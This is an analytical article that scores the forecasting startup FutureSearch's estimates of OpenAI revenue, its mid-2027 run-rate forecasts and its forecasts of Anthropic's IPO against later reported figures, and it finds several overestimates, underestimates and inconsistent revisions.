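# FutureSearch's forecasts of OpenAI revenue, compute and AI company finances, scored against reported figures

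## What is FutureSearch, and how accurate was its 2024 breakdown of OpenAI's revenue?

FutureSearch is a forecasting startup that uses AI research agents, directed and checked by people, to predict future events and estimate undisclosed facts. Dan Schwarz and Lawrence Phillips founded it in August 2023, according to a profile by the Lifeboat Foundation. Both came from Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts and are scored once the outcomes are known. Schwarz had been chief technology officer there, and had earlier built Google's internal prediction market, where employees trade on what they think will happen. FutureSearch's team page also lists a former research scientist, a former director of forecasting and several former engineers from Metaculus.

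In 2024, Schwarz explained the thinking behind the company. Forecasting tournaments ask 30 or 50 questions at a time, so the people who do well get each answer roughly right and move on. This produces good probabilities with almost no reasoning, and in Schwarz's experience, executives who see such numbers ask what to do with them. Schwarz wanted forecasters to publish the facts they rely on, their reasons and, above all, a simple model in which readers can change the numbers. The team had found that language models were bad at writing really good arguments but useful for building small models out of narrow research tasks.

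FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in having a good public record, and it grades much of that record itself. It has had clients from early on, and it reserved some of the numbers behind a follow-up study of OpenAI for a paid report.

### Some terms

Most published revenue figures for AI companies are run rates (also called annualized revenue, or ARR), meaning revenue from a recent month or few weeks scaled up to a year. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took in $300 million in August 2024, a run rate of $3.6 billion, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Willison (2024). Epoch AI (2026) put the run rate above $40 billion by August 2026. Recognized revenue is what a company books for a completed period under accounting rules, and at a fast-growing company it is much lower than the run rate. For example, in FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025),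 OpenAI's run rate for December 2024 is $6 billion, while its revenue for the whole year is $3.7 billion.

An estimate is a figure for something that has already happened but hasn't been disclosed, such as the number of people paying for ChatGPT in June 2024, while a forecast is about something that hasn't happened yet, such as OpenAI's revenue in 2027. Forecasters often give a range, using percentiles. They think the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below their 10th percentile, a 50% chance of falling below their median and a 90% chance of falling below their 90th percentile. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is the 80% interval, and a well-calibrated forecaster's intervals contain the outcome about 80% of the time. FutureSearch's May 2025 forecast of OpenAI's run rate in mid-2027 had a median of $39 billion and an 80% interval from $11 billion to $70 billion.

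The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts, and FutureSearch uses it on its leaderboard of AI forecasters. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

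### The June 2024 breakdown

In June 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the company's annualized revenue had reached $3.4 billion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI revenue doubles to $3.4 billion in six months, report says*, an OpenAI spokesperson called the numbers "inaccurate" without explaining how. Nobody outside the company knew which products the money came from.

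FutureSearch posted a summary of its answer on the Effective Altruism Forum on July 10. *A breakdown of OpenAI's revenue* (dschwarz, Phillips and colleagues, 2024; "dschwarz" is Schwarz's username) splits the total into four parts. Three are ChatGPT subscriptions: Plus for individuals, Enterprise for large organizations and Team for smaller ones. The fourth is the API (application programming interface), through which developers pay to use OpenAI's models in their own software.

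| Product | Subscribers or seats | Price per month | Run rate, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | 7.7 million | $20 | $1.9 billion |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 1.2 million | $50 | $714 million |
| API | – | – | $510 million |
| ChatGPT Team | 980,000 | $25 | $290 million |

The four lines add up to $3.41 billion because the API line is a remainder. In its full report, FutureSearch multiplied seats by price for each ChatGPT plan, subtracted the result from Altman's $3.4 billion and assigned the rest to the API. With the unrounded seat counts, the remainder is about $540 million. With Plus rounded up to $1.9 billion, it is $496 million, the figure FutureSearch used in its next study, and $510 million is exactly 15% of the total. These small differences show that nobody had measured API revenue directly, and any mistake in the seat counts also makes the API estimate wrong.

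So the $3.4 billion total came from Altman, and FutureSearch estimated only how it was split. It nevertheless concluded that Altman's "surprising" figure now looked "quite plausible", which is close to circular. At most, its work could show that ChatGPT subscriptions might account for $2.9 billion of the total. Some press coverage omitted the distinction between Altman's total and FutureSearch's split. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT may have more paid subscribers than this popular streaming service* presented the $3.4 billion itself as the finding of a new study.

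FutureSearch estimated seat counts from patchy evidence that varied in quality. For Plus, it had data from electronic receipts up to the start of April. It extrapolated to June by analogy with other viral consumer apps, and used mobile subscriber figures to infer how many customers lived outside the United States. For Enterprise, OpenAI had announced 150,000 users in January and 600,000 in April, according to VentureBeat. FutureSearch extended that growth to June and applied a price that OpenAI had quoted to someone who asked. For Team, it had almost no data, so it used the ratio of enterprise seats to team seats from comparable software products.

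The AI agents failed at that last step. dschwarz and Phillips (2024) cross-posted the breakdown to the forum LessWrong, where a reader asked how much of the research was autonomous. Schwarz answered that AI had done all of it with a few exceptions. One was the Team count, because the agents could not find good ratios and this was the part "requiring the most judgment". People had also written or revised most of the final wording and checked every data point by hand.

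FutureSearch gave no percentiles for its estimates. It was "fairly confident" that the true values were close to its own, and was still working out how to attach confidence intervals. We therefore can't test its calibration, only measure how far off each number was. In the full report, FutureSearch described its assumptions as conservative, so ChatGPT revenue might well be substantially higher than stated but was unlikely to be much lower. Since the API estimate is what remains of total revenue after subtracting ChatGPT, this implies that API revenue was unlikely to be much higher than $510 million.

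### The objections on the forums

The next day, a commenter named Kei pointed out that The Information had reported in *A Peek Behind OpenAI's Financials* that the API's run rate was already $1 billion in March, triple its level in mid-2023. That is about twice FutureSearch's figure, and for a date three months earlier. Kei added that, according to another article in The Information, OpenAI was also getting about $200 million a year from its share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

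Phillips replied with an argument about growth. Plus and Enterprise together were worth about $1.9 billion at the start of April, based on what Phillips considered fairly reliable data. With another $300 million from smaller sources and $1 billion from the API, OpenAI would have been at $3.2 billion by the end of March. But Altman's figure for mid-June was $3.4 billion, so revenue would have grown by $1.2 billion in the first three months of the year and then by only $200 million in the next two and a half. Phillips thought this was possible but "a little surprising".

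It is a decent argument, and the sort that Schwarz wanted forecasters to publish, because a reader can see that it depends on the receipt data for Plus and on the assumption that a sudden slowdown in spring 2024 was unlikely. OpenAI's later seat counts make a slowdown more plausible, at least among business customers.

Phillips conceded that the team had ignored Azure. If the $3.4 billion included Microsoft's payments, then so did the API remainder. Removing them would leave only about $310 million for OpenAI's own API, but FutureSearch did not change its $510 million figure.

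On LessWrong, a reader, RobertM, distrusted the data brokers cited for the Plus count and asked for independent confirmation of either the Plus or the API figure. Schwarz said that a bug had made the system cite the weaker sources and omit a better one that agreed with them. RobertM was also unsure about the ratio of Enterprise to Team seats but would have been surprised "if it was off by a large integer multiple", although it probably was off by that much.

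### What came out in September 2024

On September 5, OpenAI announced that it had just passed 1 million paid users across Enterprise, Team and Edu, a plan for universities that it had launched in May. Bloomberg (2024) compared this with 600,000 in April, a figure that excluded Edu. OpenAI told PYMNTS (2024) that the 1 million figure counts paid seats, so it is directly comparable with FutureSearch's. On September 12, The Information reported a leaked email in which Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote that the company had more than 10 million Plus subscribers and 1 million people on higher-priced plans.

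In *OpenAI's Financials*, FutureSearch checked its estimates against the leak. It called its Plus and API estimates accurate, its Team estimate "way too high" and its Enterprise estimate "possibly accurate, but probably too high".

The grade for Plus is fair. Going from 7.7 million to 10 million in three months takes growth of about 9% a month, which is believable for ChatGPT in 2024. The New York Times' *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year* (2024) also put the number of people paying $20 a month at roughly 10 million. Still, a September figure gives only a rough idea of the June number, which would have been 8.6 million with growth of 5% a month and 6.6 million with 15%. The estimate was roughly right, which was a real achievement given the evidence the team had.

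FutureSearch estimated that Enterprise had 1.2 million seats in June. Three months later, OpenAI had about 1 million seats on Enterprise, Team and Edu combined. The estimate was therefore too high, unless Enterprise shrank at a time when it was growing quickly. FutureSearch has since corrected its estimate for Team to around 100,000 seats, which leaves at most about 900,000 of the September total for Enterprise.

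The Enterprise and Team estimates look worse combined than either grade suggests. FutureSearch estimated 2.17 million seats across the two plans in June. Linear interpolation between OpenAI's April and September counts gives a little under 800,000 for mid-June, so the estimate was probably too high by a factor of nearly three. Part of the error may have come from treating the 600,000 seats in April as Enterprise alone and adding Team seats to them, whereas OpenAI used 600,000 as the April value of its combined business total.

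FutureSearch admits the Team error and blames its benchmarking and extrapolation. But it gives its original estimate as 900,000, when the figure it published was 980,000. The slip is small, but it makes the miss look slightly smaller. The published estimate was almost ten times too high, judged by the company's own guess of 100,000.

### Was the API estimate right?

FutureSearch's review lists as its first takeaway that The Information "badly overestimated" OpenAI's API business and that FutureSearch's own figure of about $500 million was much more accurate in light of later disclosures. But the leak it used to check its estimates was about subscribers, and the review contains no figure for API revenue from OpenAI or anyone else.

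It also overlooks how the Team correction affects the API estimate. Cutting Team from 980,000 seats to 100,000 removes $264 million of revenue. FutureSearch's method would assign that revenue to the API, raising the API estimate from about $540 million to about $800 million. FutureSearch corrected the Team figure but left the API figure unchanged and graded it as accurate.

The API estimate could still have been right if another error cancelled this one out. Assuming $200 million from Azure and 800,000 business seats, all at the full Enterprise price, FutureSearch's figures for Plus and the API bring the total to a little over $3.0 billion. If Altman's $3.4 billion is correct, that leaves about $360 million unexplained. Either Plus had some 9.2 million subscribers in June, or the API was bringing in closer to $870 million. An error of that size would still leave the Plus estimate reasonably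 accurate, but not the API estimate.

The later evidence on API revenue is mixed. According to documents The New York Times saw in September 2024, OpenAI expected $2.7 billion that year from ChatGPT and $1 billion from other businesses using its technology. For a steadily growing product, a calendar year's revenue is fairly close to the midyear run rate, so on a plain reading the $1 billion is about double FutureSearch's estimate, or somewhat less once Azure revenue is subtracted.

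A reading more favorable to FutureSearch is that the "ChatGPT" line in the documents meant consumer subscriptions only. Its $2.7 billion is 73% of the expected total of $3.7 billion, and in October Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that roughly 75% of the business came from paying consumers, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Says 75% of Its Revenue Comes From Paying Consumers* (2024). The similar percentages support this reading. If it is right, the other $1 billion includes Enterprise and Team as well as the API, which leaves room for around half a billion dollars of API revenue.

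The best direct support is a table in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion*, drawn from OpenAI projections that The Information obtained. It puts 2024 API revenue at about $0.5 billion. But the table's 2024 entries look rounded to the nearest half billion, and they add up to $4 billion when the reported total was $3.7 billion. Actual API revenue of $700 million would be consistent with the table.

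In August 2026 FutureSearch published a much tougher assessment of its other 2024 study of OpenAI, on the API's profit margins, in *Is OpenAI Profitable?* (2024). The original had described API revenue as falling. FutureSearch now calls that plainly wrong, citing OpenAI's statement to CNBC in June 2025 that the API made up about a third of a $10 billion run rate. It presents this as growth of six to seven times in a year, from $500 million to $3.3 billion. OpenAI's total run rate roughly tripled over the same period, so if the API had really been at $1 billion in mid-2024, it would have grown only slightly faster than the rest of the company. That doesn't prove the higher figure, since API use did rise sharply that year, but it is a reason to doubt the $500 million base as well as the trend. The 2026 assessment does not question that base.

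The API estimate therefore remains unconfirmed. Most of the evidence fits a figure between $500 million and $900 million. FutureSearch's estimate is at the bottom of that range, and The Information's $1 billion for March is somewhat above the top.

The breakdown's broad conclusions were more accurate than its numbers. FutureSearch had argued that apps mattered much more to OpenAI than the API, and consumers much more than companies. Friar's 75% figure supports this, and if anything the breakdown understated the point by putting Plus at only 55% of revenue. Reading the post in July 2024 would have given people a better understanding of what kind of business OpenAI was.

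FutureSearch repeated the post's errors in later work. Its margin study used $496 million as the API's yearly revenue, and its May 2025 forecast reused both the API and the Enterprise estimates. In that forecast, FutureSearch introduced the $510 million with the words "estimates suggest", without mentioning that the estimate was its own. It also listed Enterprise subscribers as 150,000 in January 2024, 600,000 in April, 1.2 million in June and more than 2 million in February 2025, as though all four were the same kind of observation. By then OpenAI's September count had been public for eight months, and FutureSearch had already conceded that the 1.2 million was probably too high. Replacing that figure with the September count would have shown business seats growing by about two-thirds in five months, instead of doubling in two.

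## How have its forecasts of OpenAI's revenue in mid-2027 held up?

In May 2025, FutureSearch reused those 2024 estimates to forecast OpenAI's run rate in mid-2027, giving a median of $39 billion and an 80% interval from $11 billion to $70 billion. OpenAI passed $39 billion in the summer of 2026, almost a year early. But mid-2027 is still seven months away, and according to the latest reports, growth has stalled.

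### The May 2025 forecast

FutureSearch started from OpenAI's March 2025 revenue run rate of $8 billion, which it believed was roughly tripling each year. Revenue only had to double each year to reach $39 billion by mid-2027.

In FutureSearch's median forecast, ChatGPT would have 62 million paying consumers, enterprise plans would bring in $9 billion a year, and the API would bring in $5 billion. AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, would add $3.7 billion. Most of the agent revenue would come from 1.1 million people paying $200 a month for assistants such as Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing long research reports. The median forecast assumed no revenue from AI software engineers or AI researchers, meaning agents that replace a human worker.

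FutureSearch expected slower growth for many reasons. Anthropic was winning programmers, Google had caught up on model quality, and developers could easily switch API providers, which pushed prices down. Microsoft was turning from a partner into a competitor, senior researchers kept leaving, and OpenAI was short of computing capacity. FutureSearch also thought that tripling would be hard to sustain without a big market for agents, and it didn't expect many agents that could fully replace people by mid-2027.

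In the 10th percentile scenario, these problems accumulate and revenue peaks in 2026. In the 90th percentile scenario, OpenAI is first to sell agents that do the work of customer service staff, programmers and researchers. FutureSearch cited reporting by The Information that OpenAI was projecting $44 billion for 2027, slightly more than FutureSearch's median forecast.

### The $100 billion path

FutureSearch had also published a much higher number for the same date. It had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligence during 2027. That would be extremely expensive, so FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* examines how OpenAI could reach a run rate of $100 billion by the middle of that year.

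| Source of revenue | Early 2025 | Mid-2027, $100 billion path | Mid-2027, median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | $3.8 billion | $14.5 billion | about $21 billion (by subtraction) |
| Enterprise | $2.3 billion | $17.4 billion | $9 billion |
| Agents | $0.5 billion | $62.6 billion | $3.7 billion |
| API | not listed | not listed | $5 billion |
| Total | $6.6 billion | $94.5 billion | $39 billion |

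Agents supply two-thirds of the total on this path, growing 125-fold in a little over two years. (FutureSearch gives the total as $99 billion in its text. The missing $4.5 billion may be the API, which it had ruled out as a major source of growth.)

The path describes where the money could come from if AI progressed as it does in the scenario. FutureSearch didn't think this was the most likely outcome, as its own median shows, but its wording made this easy to miss. It concluded that OpenAI "could reasonably achieve" $100 billion, and the only condition it stated was that AI continue to improve at recent rates, whereas in *AI 2027* progress speeds up dramatically.

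In a forum argument with a member of the *AI 2027* team, a critic noted that FutureSearch had put ChatGPT's paying subscribers at 27 million for April 2025, when the actual figure was 20 million. The critic argued that overestimating growth in the only period anyone could check was a reason to distrust the rest of the projection. The critic also thought FutureSearch was implicitly giving OpenAI a near-monopoly on agents, even though OpenBrain's lead in the scenario is only three to nine months and large companies often take longer than that to sign a software contract.

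The team member replied that the scenario was a plausible story on the fast side and that nobody was offering its revenue as an unconditional median. They added that OpenBrain's revenue represented that of whichever AI company was earning the most, not necessarily OpenAI's, even though FutureSearch had built its breakdown around OpenAI. The critic answered that they would still disagree even if AI progressed as the scenario assumed, because turning better AI into sales would take longer than the scenario allowed.

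The team member has a point about the definition. You and Bye (2026) note in *An update on AI's most important number* that Anthropic's run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, so a forecast of the top company's revenue is now different from a forecast of OpenAI's. The critic was right about the subscriber count but seems to have been too pessimistic about how fast businesses would buy. OpenAI told Fortune that its enterprise run rate doubled in the third quarter of 2026.

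### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI's revenue run rate topped $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, quoted in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). It stayed near $25 billion from February 2026 through the spring. By August it was above $40 billion, with July up more than 20% from June, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* (November 2026).

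At the end of September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained a correction to $50 billion, the run rate under OpenAI's usual method. The $70 billion figure came about because investors had wanted a number comparable with Anthropic's. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales.

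This affects the scoring because $70 billion is exactly FutureSearch's 90th percentile. FutureSearch based its 2025 starting point on figures from OpenAI's executives, so the lower series is the fair one to use.

Recognized revenue is lower still. OpenAI booked $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $27 billion annualized, and then $10 billion in the third, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Part of the gap comes from rapid growth within each quarter, and part may come from how OpenAI calculates its run rate. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes the run rate as recent subscription income combined with a projection of how much customers will use OpenAI's products over a year, which could be optimistic. The third quarter annualizes to $40 billion, so OpenAI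 has reached FutureSearch's median even on recognized revenue.

The newest figure for OpenAI's revenue is roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

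The figures below, which FutureSearch did not calculate, help in judging its forecast before mid-2027. The first two columns of figures assume that OpenAI's run rate grows at a constant rate from $8 billion at the end of March 2025 to FutureSearch's median or 90th percentile at the end of June 2027. The third assumes that the run rate keeps tripling every year, as FutureSearch thought it was doing at the time.

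| End of | On course for $39 billion | On course for $70 billion | Tripling every year | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $14 billion | $16 billion | $18 billion | over $20 billion |
| May 2026 | $18 billion | $25 billion | $29 billion | about $25 billion |
| September 2026 | $23 billion | $34 billion | $42 billion | near $50 billion |
| November 2026 | $26 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion | about $50 billion |
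| June 2027 | $39 billion | $70 billion | $95 billion | – |

So far, extending the trend would have predicted OpenAI's revenue much more accurately than FutureSearch's judgment did. The comparison is a little harsh because it assumes steady growth, while FutureSearch expected growth to slow, which would put revenue above the steady path until the forecast date. But OpenAI's revenue has been at or above even the 90th percentile path at every date in the table.

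FutureSearch still had reason to expect a slowdown. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year, as You and Bye point out. Epoch AI fitted a growth rate of 3.2 times a year to OpenAI's figures from the end of 2023 to August 2025, and history gave little reason to expect that rate to last. Many other forecasters were cautious too. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, participants underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

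### Which parts were wrong?

OpenAI's revenue has exceeded the forecast mostly because of business customers. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that they supplied more than half of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and credits coding agents among other products. That is over $5 billion in three months, or more than $20 billion a year. FutureSearch's median forecast for enterprise plans, the API and agents together was $17.7 billion for mid-2027, nine months later.

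The API may account for part of the shortfall. FutureSearch modeled API revenue as a fixed share of revenue, so if its 2024 estimate was too low, its $5 billion forecast for 2027 probably was too.

FutureSearch rightly saw agents as the main way revenue could beat its median. But it mistakenly tied substantial revenue from software engineering to agents that replace engineers, at prices closer to salaries, and left these out of its median altogether. You and Bye suggest that the industry's revenue surged because coding agents reached a critical threshold in late 2025. Much of that money seems to have come from ordinary subscriptions and usage fees, with engineers still employed and using the tools. FutureSearch's assumption that there would be no AI software engineers by mid-2027 may yet prove correct, but it was a poor guide to revenue.

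FutureSearch was also right about much of the competition. Anthropic did win in coding, and later overtook OpenAI. FutureSearch expected such competition to hold down OpenAI's revenue, but the market grew fast enough for both companies to beat the median forecast.

FutureSearch's forecast of 62 million paying consumers in mid-2027 looks low. OpenAI reported more than 50 million in February 2026, when steady growth toward the forecast would have given it about 29 million. In December it announced more than 100 million paying subscribers, but that total includes business plans (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Consumers alone have passed 62 million unless more than 38 million of those subscriptions are business seats. Consumer revenue is closer to the forecast. If businesses supplied over half of third-quarter revenue, everything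 else came to less than $20 billion a year, compared with about $21 billion in FutureSearch's median forecast.

FutureSearch's 2025 model did not include advertising, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in February 2026, but this omission explains little of the error. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts advertising revenue at a $1 billion run rate at the end of August, when the company's total run rate was above $40 billion.

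But FutureSearch has done badly on advertising since then. On November 14 it forecast a run rate of about $1.8 billion by December and gave only a 9% chance of $2.5 to $3 billion. It argued that few ChatGPT conversations involve anything to buy and that OpenAI had little room left to show more ads. Within three weeks, Friar said advertising was at a $3 billion run rate after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). A shopping holiday is an odd time to measure a run rate, and the figure may well fall. But FutureSearch had listed the seasonal lift as one way to reach the higher number, and even the earlier $2 billion was above its median. If the 9% forecast resolves yes, its Brier score is 0.83, close to the worst possible score of 1.

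### The 2026 revisions

In June 2026, FutureSearch said its May 2025 forecast was superseded. It has since published five median forecasts for mid-2027. The last column below shows the monthly growth needed to reach each median from the latest run rate, counting from the end of May, July or September.

| Published | Latest reported run rate | Median for mid-2027 | Growth needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
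| June 10 | about $25 billion | $42 billion | 4% |
| August 20 | over $40 billion | $64.5 billion | 4.5% |
| August 29 | over $40 billion | $66 billion | 4.5% |
| October 16 | near $50 billion | $92 billion | 7% |
| November 14 | near $50 billion | $95 billion | 7.5% |

Every revision raised FutureSearch's forecast. A long run of increases is a warning sign that a forecaster reacts too little to news, because if you can predict the direction of the next revision, the forecaster should have made it already.

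The run of four increases is weaker evidence of a miss than it looks, because two are tiny and both large ones followed the same summer surge. In August, FutureSearch did little more than apply its old growth rate to a higher starting point. The June median is stronger evidence. FutureSearch expected OpenAI to take more than a year to grow from $25 billion to $42 billion, and OpenAI made nearly all of that gain by August, though FutureSearch made the forecast after a plateau of several months.

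In October, FutureSearch raised its median to $92 billion. At August's growth rate, the higher starting point would have justified only about $75 billion, so FutureSearch had also become more optimistic about growth. OpenAI then reportedly didn't grow at all for two months. Reaching $95 billion by the end of June from $50 billion at the end of November would require growth of almost 10% a month. Even FutureSearch's new 10th percentile, $64 billion, would require about 3.5% a month.

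The May 2025 forecast could still prove more accurate than the November 2026 one. If OpenAI's revenue stays at $50 billion, the May 2025 median will have been $11 billion too low and the November 2026 median $45 billion too high. The May 2025 interval will also contain the actual figure unless growth averages more than about 5% a month from now on. Revenue grew much faster than that in July, so a short plateau is only weak evidence of which forecast will be closer.

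FutureSearch describes its $95 billion forecast as well above OpenAI's internal target of $62 billion for mid-2027, but that target looks out of date. In October, OpenAI expected to reach about $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by 董 in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. And if $50 billion in November was 20% below expectations, OpenAI had expected roughly $62 billion that month. Against those plans, $95 billion by the following June is fairly ordinary, but OpenAI is behind on them.

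The same November forecast contains other outdated or conflicting inputs. FutureSearch describes ChatGPT as stuck at around 900 million weekly users, although OpenAI had announced more than 1 billion in August. It also says both that enterprise revenue has overtaken consumer revenue and that consumer subscriptions make up about 60% of total revenue.

### AI 2027's timelines and its grades

FutureSearch's work on *AI 2027* went beyond revenue. FutureSearch (2025) said that its forecasters and AI experts had contributed five major forecasts, including when AI might fully automate software development and how much AI might speed up AI research. The forecast about automating software development concerns what *AI 2027* calls a superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027 in the scenario.

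In early 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress on quantitative measures ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. It had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research.

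Coding ability gets two very different grades, depending on the baseline. Both grades measure growth in the length of programming tasks, in human working time, that AI completes with 80% reliability. This length grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical trajectory from the scenario authors' April 2025 model that leads to a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they published, which contained an error. By the time of the grading, Daniel Kokotajlo, a lead author of the scenario, had a median of 2029 for full coding automation, and another author had one in the early 2030s. The grades apply to the scenario as a whole, so they are weak evidence of how good FutureSearch's own contributions were.

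Revenue was one of the few measures to exceed the scenario's forecast. The scenario had $18 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. For 2026 it has the leading company at $55 billion, which is close to OpenAI's current run rate and below Anthropic's. This counts against the argument that such revenue depended on the scenario's AI progress, because revenue kept pace with the forecast even though progress was a third slower by its authors' measure. However, to stay on FutureSearch's path, OpenAI would have to double its run rate again by the end of June.

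## How have its 2026 forecasts of listings, losses, compute and model releases fared?

FutureSearch's forecasts of OpenAI's revenue won't resolve until mid-2027, but several of its other 2026 forecasts have already resolved. The biggest test was Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

### Anthropic's IPO

On October 26, Anthropic published its S-1, the document that US companies must file before selling shares. The table shows that day's forecasts from FutureSearch's *Anthropic and OpenAI IPO Dates and Valuations* (2026).

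| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date Anthropic sets its share price | November 18 | November 24 | February 15 | November 18 |
| Value at the end of the first day's trading | $1.26 trillion | $1.81 trillion | $2.52 trillion | $1.28 trillion |

Both outcomes were just inside the 80% interval. November 18 was about as early as the rules allowed. FutureSearch (2026) had worked out that Anthropic couldn't start marketing the shares before November 10 and would need about a week. Its median of November 24 was sensible, given press reports pointing to Thanksgiving week, and the six-day error was small.

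The value is harder to score because it depends on which shares are counted. The $1.28 trillion figure counts only the 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the sale. A fully diluted count adds shares that employees and others are due to receive or can still buy, which puts Anthropic's value at about $1.76 trillion, within 3% of FutureSearch's median. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, used the smaller count. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, valued the company at more than $2 trillion at its opening price of $111.50, which requires the larger count.

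FutureSearch hadn't settled which share count to use when it made the forecast. On October 26, it called the choice ambiguous and expected it to change the answer by 5% to 10%, but it changed the answer by more than a third. On November 14, five days before the listing, FutureSearch switched its other market value forecasts to shares outstanding. It left this forecast at its October value, then graded it on shares outstanding as well.

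Most of the apparent error comes from comparing a diluted forecast with an undiluted result. FutureSearch started from investors' talk of about $1.5 trillion, which it described as fully diluted in *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026). It assumed a sale at $1.5 to $1.6 trillion and a first-day gain of 10% to 20%. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, or about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, and they closed 17% higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. FutureSearch's reasoning was almost exactly right, though it did not choose the share count that would have shown this.

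Its earlier forecasts were less accurate.

| Forecast made | Median date | Error | Median value | Against $1.28 trillion | Against $1.76 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 | March 12, 2027 | 113 days late | $560 billion | 56% too low | 68% too low |
| June 10 | December 15 | 27 days late | $1.10 trillion | 14% too low | 38% too low |
| August 20 | October 26 | 23 days early | $1.82 trillion | 42% too high | 3% too high |
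| October 26 | November 24 | 6 days late | $1.81 trillion | 41% too high | 3% too high |

The March value forecast was clearly too low. FutureSearch's *How to Forecast IPO Dates and Valuations* (2026) gives its 90th percentile as $873 billion. A week later, Anthropic announced that its run rate had jumped from $19 billion to $30 billion, and FutureSearch's *Anthropic IPO Valuation Forecast After the $30B Run Rate Announcement* (2026) raised the 90th percentile to $1.04 trillion, which was still too low on either count. The March interval for the listing date contained the outcome, but it ran from August 2026 to "never", so only a listing before August 2026 could have fallen outside it.

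The June value forecast looks the best of the four on the official count, but probably by accident, because FutureSearch based it on Anthropic's $965 billion private valuation, and such valuations normally use diluted shares too.

The next forecast of Anthropic's value to resolve is for 90 days after the IPO. On November 14, FutureSearch cut its median from $1.65 trillion to $1.16 trillion. Nearly all of this cut came from switching share counts, which by itself would have lowered the median to about $1.2 trillion. The median has since fallen to $1.07 trillion, with an interval from $680 billion to $1.7 trillion. Anthropic was worth $1.09 trillion on November 24, but Forlini reported in early December that the shares had risen to about 45% above the offer price, which values the company at almost $1.6 trillion, near the top of the interval.

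### FutureSearch against prediction markets

FutureSearch compares its IPO forecasts with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. All the events in this table happened, so higher probabilities score better.

| Question | Date of forecast | FutureSearch | Polymarket | Brier scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lists before OpenAI | June 10 (market undated) | 63% | 83% | 0.137 and 0.029 |
| Anthropic lists before OpenAI | October 26 | 93% | 96% | 0.005 and 0.002 |
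| Anthropic lists by November 30 | October 26 | 57% | 88% | 0.185 and 0.014 |
| Anthropic lists by December 31 | October 26 | 79% | 95% | 0.044 and 0.003 |

FutureSearch concedes that the market's 83% was better than its own 63%. But it doesn't date the 83%, and its own forecast had reached 85% by August 6, so the two were about level if the market price is from August. The concession is probably fair, because Dune (2026), a data platform, found that traders in June favored Anthropic to list first. But without a date for the market price, the two Brier scores in the first row aren't a proper comparison.

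The October gap on the same question may not be a real disagreement. The FutureSearch (2026) question resolves no if neither company lists by the end of 2027. In that case, the market rules in Orrery's *Will Anthropic or OpenAI IPO first?* split the payout equally between the two companies. FutureSearch thought neither company listing was the main way Anthropic could fail to be first, so its 93% is equivalent to about 96% under the market's rules.

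The market clearly predicted the timing better than FutureSearch did. On October 16 it put the chance of a listing by the end of November at 55%, close to the chance implied by FutureSearch's median of November 24. When the S-1 came out, the market's probability rose to 88%, while FutureSearch kept its median and mostly lowered the chance of a very late listing. FutureSearch worried that investors would resist the price, that the filing would need to be amended, and about a court case over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. It later admitted that none of these had delayed the IPO.

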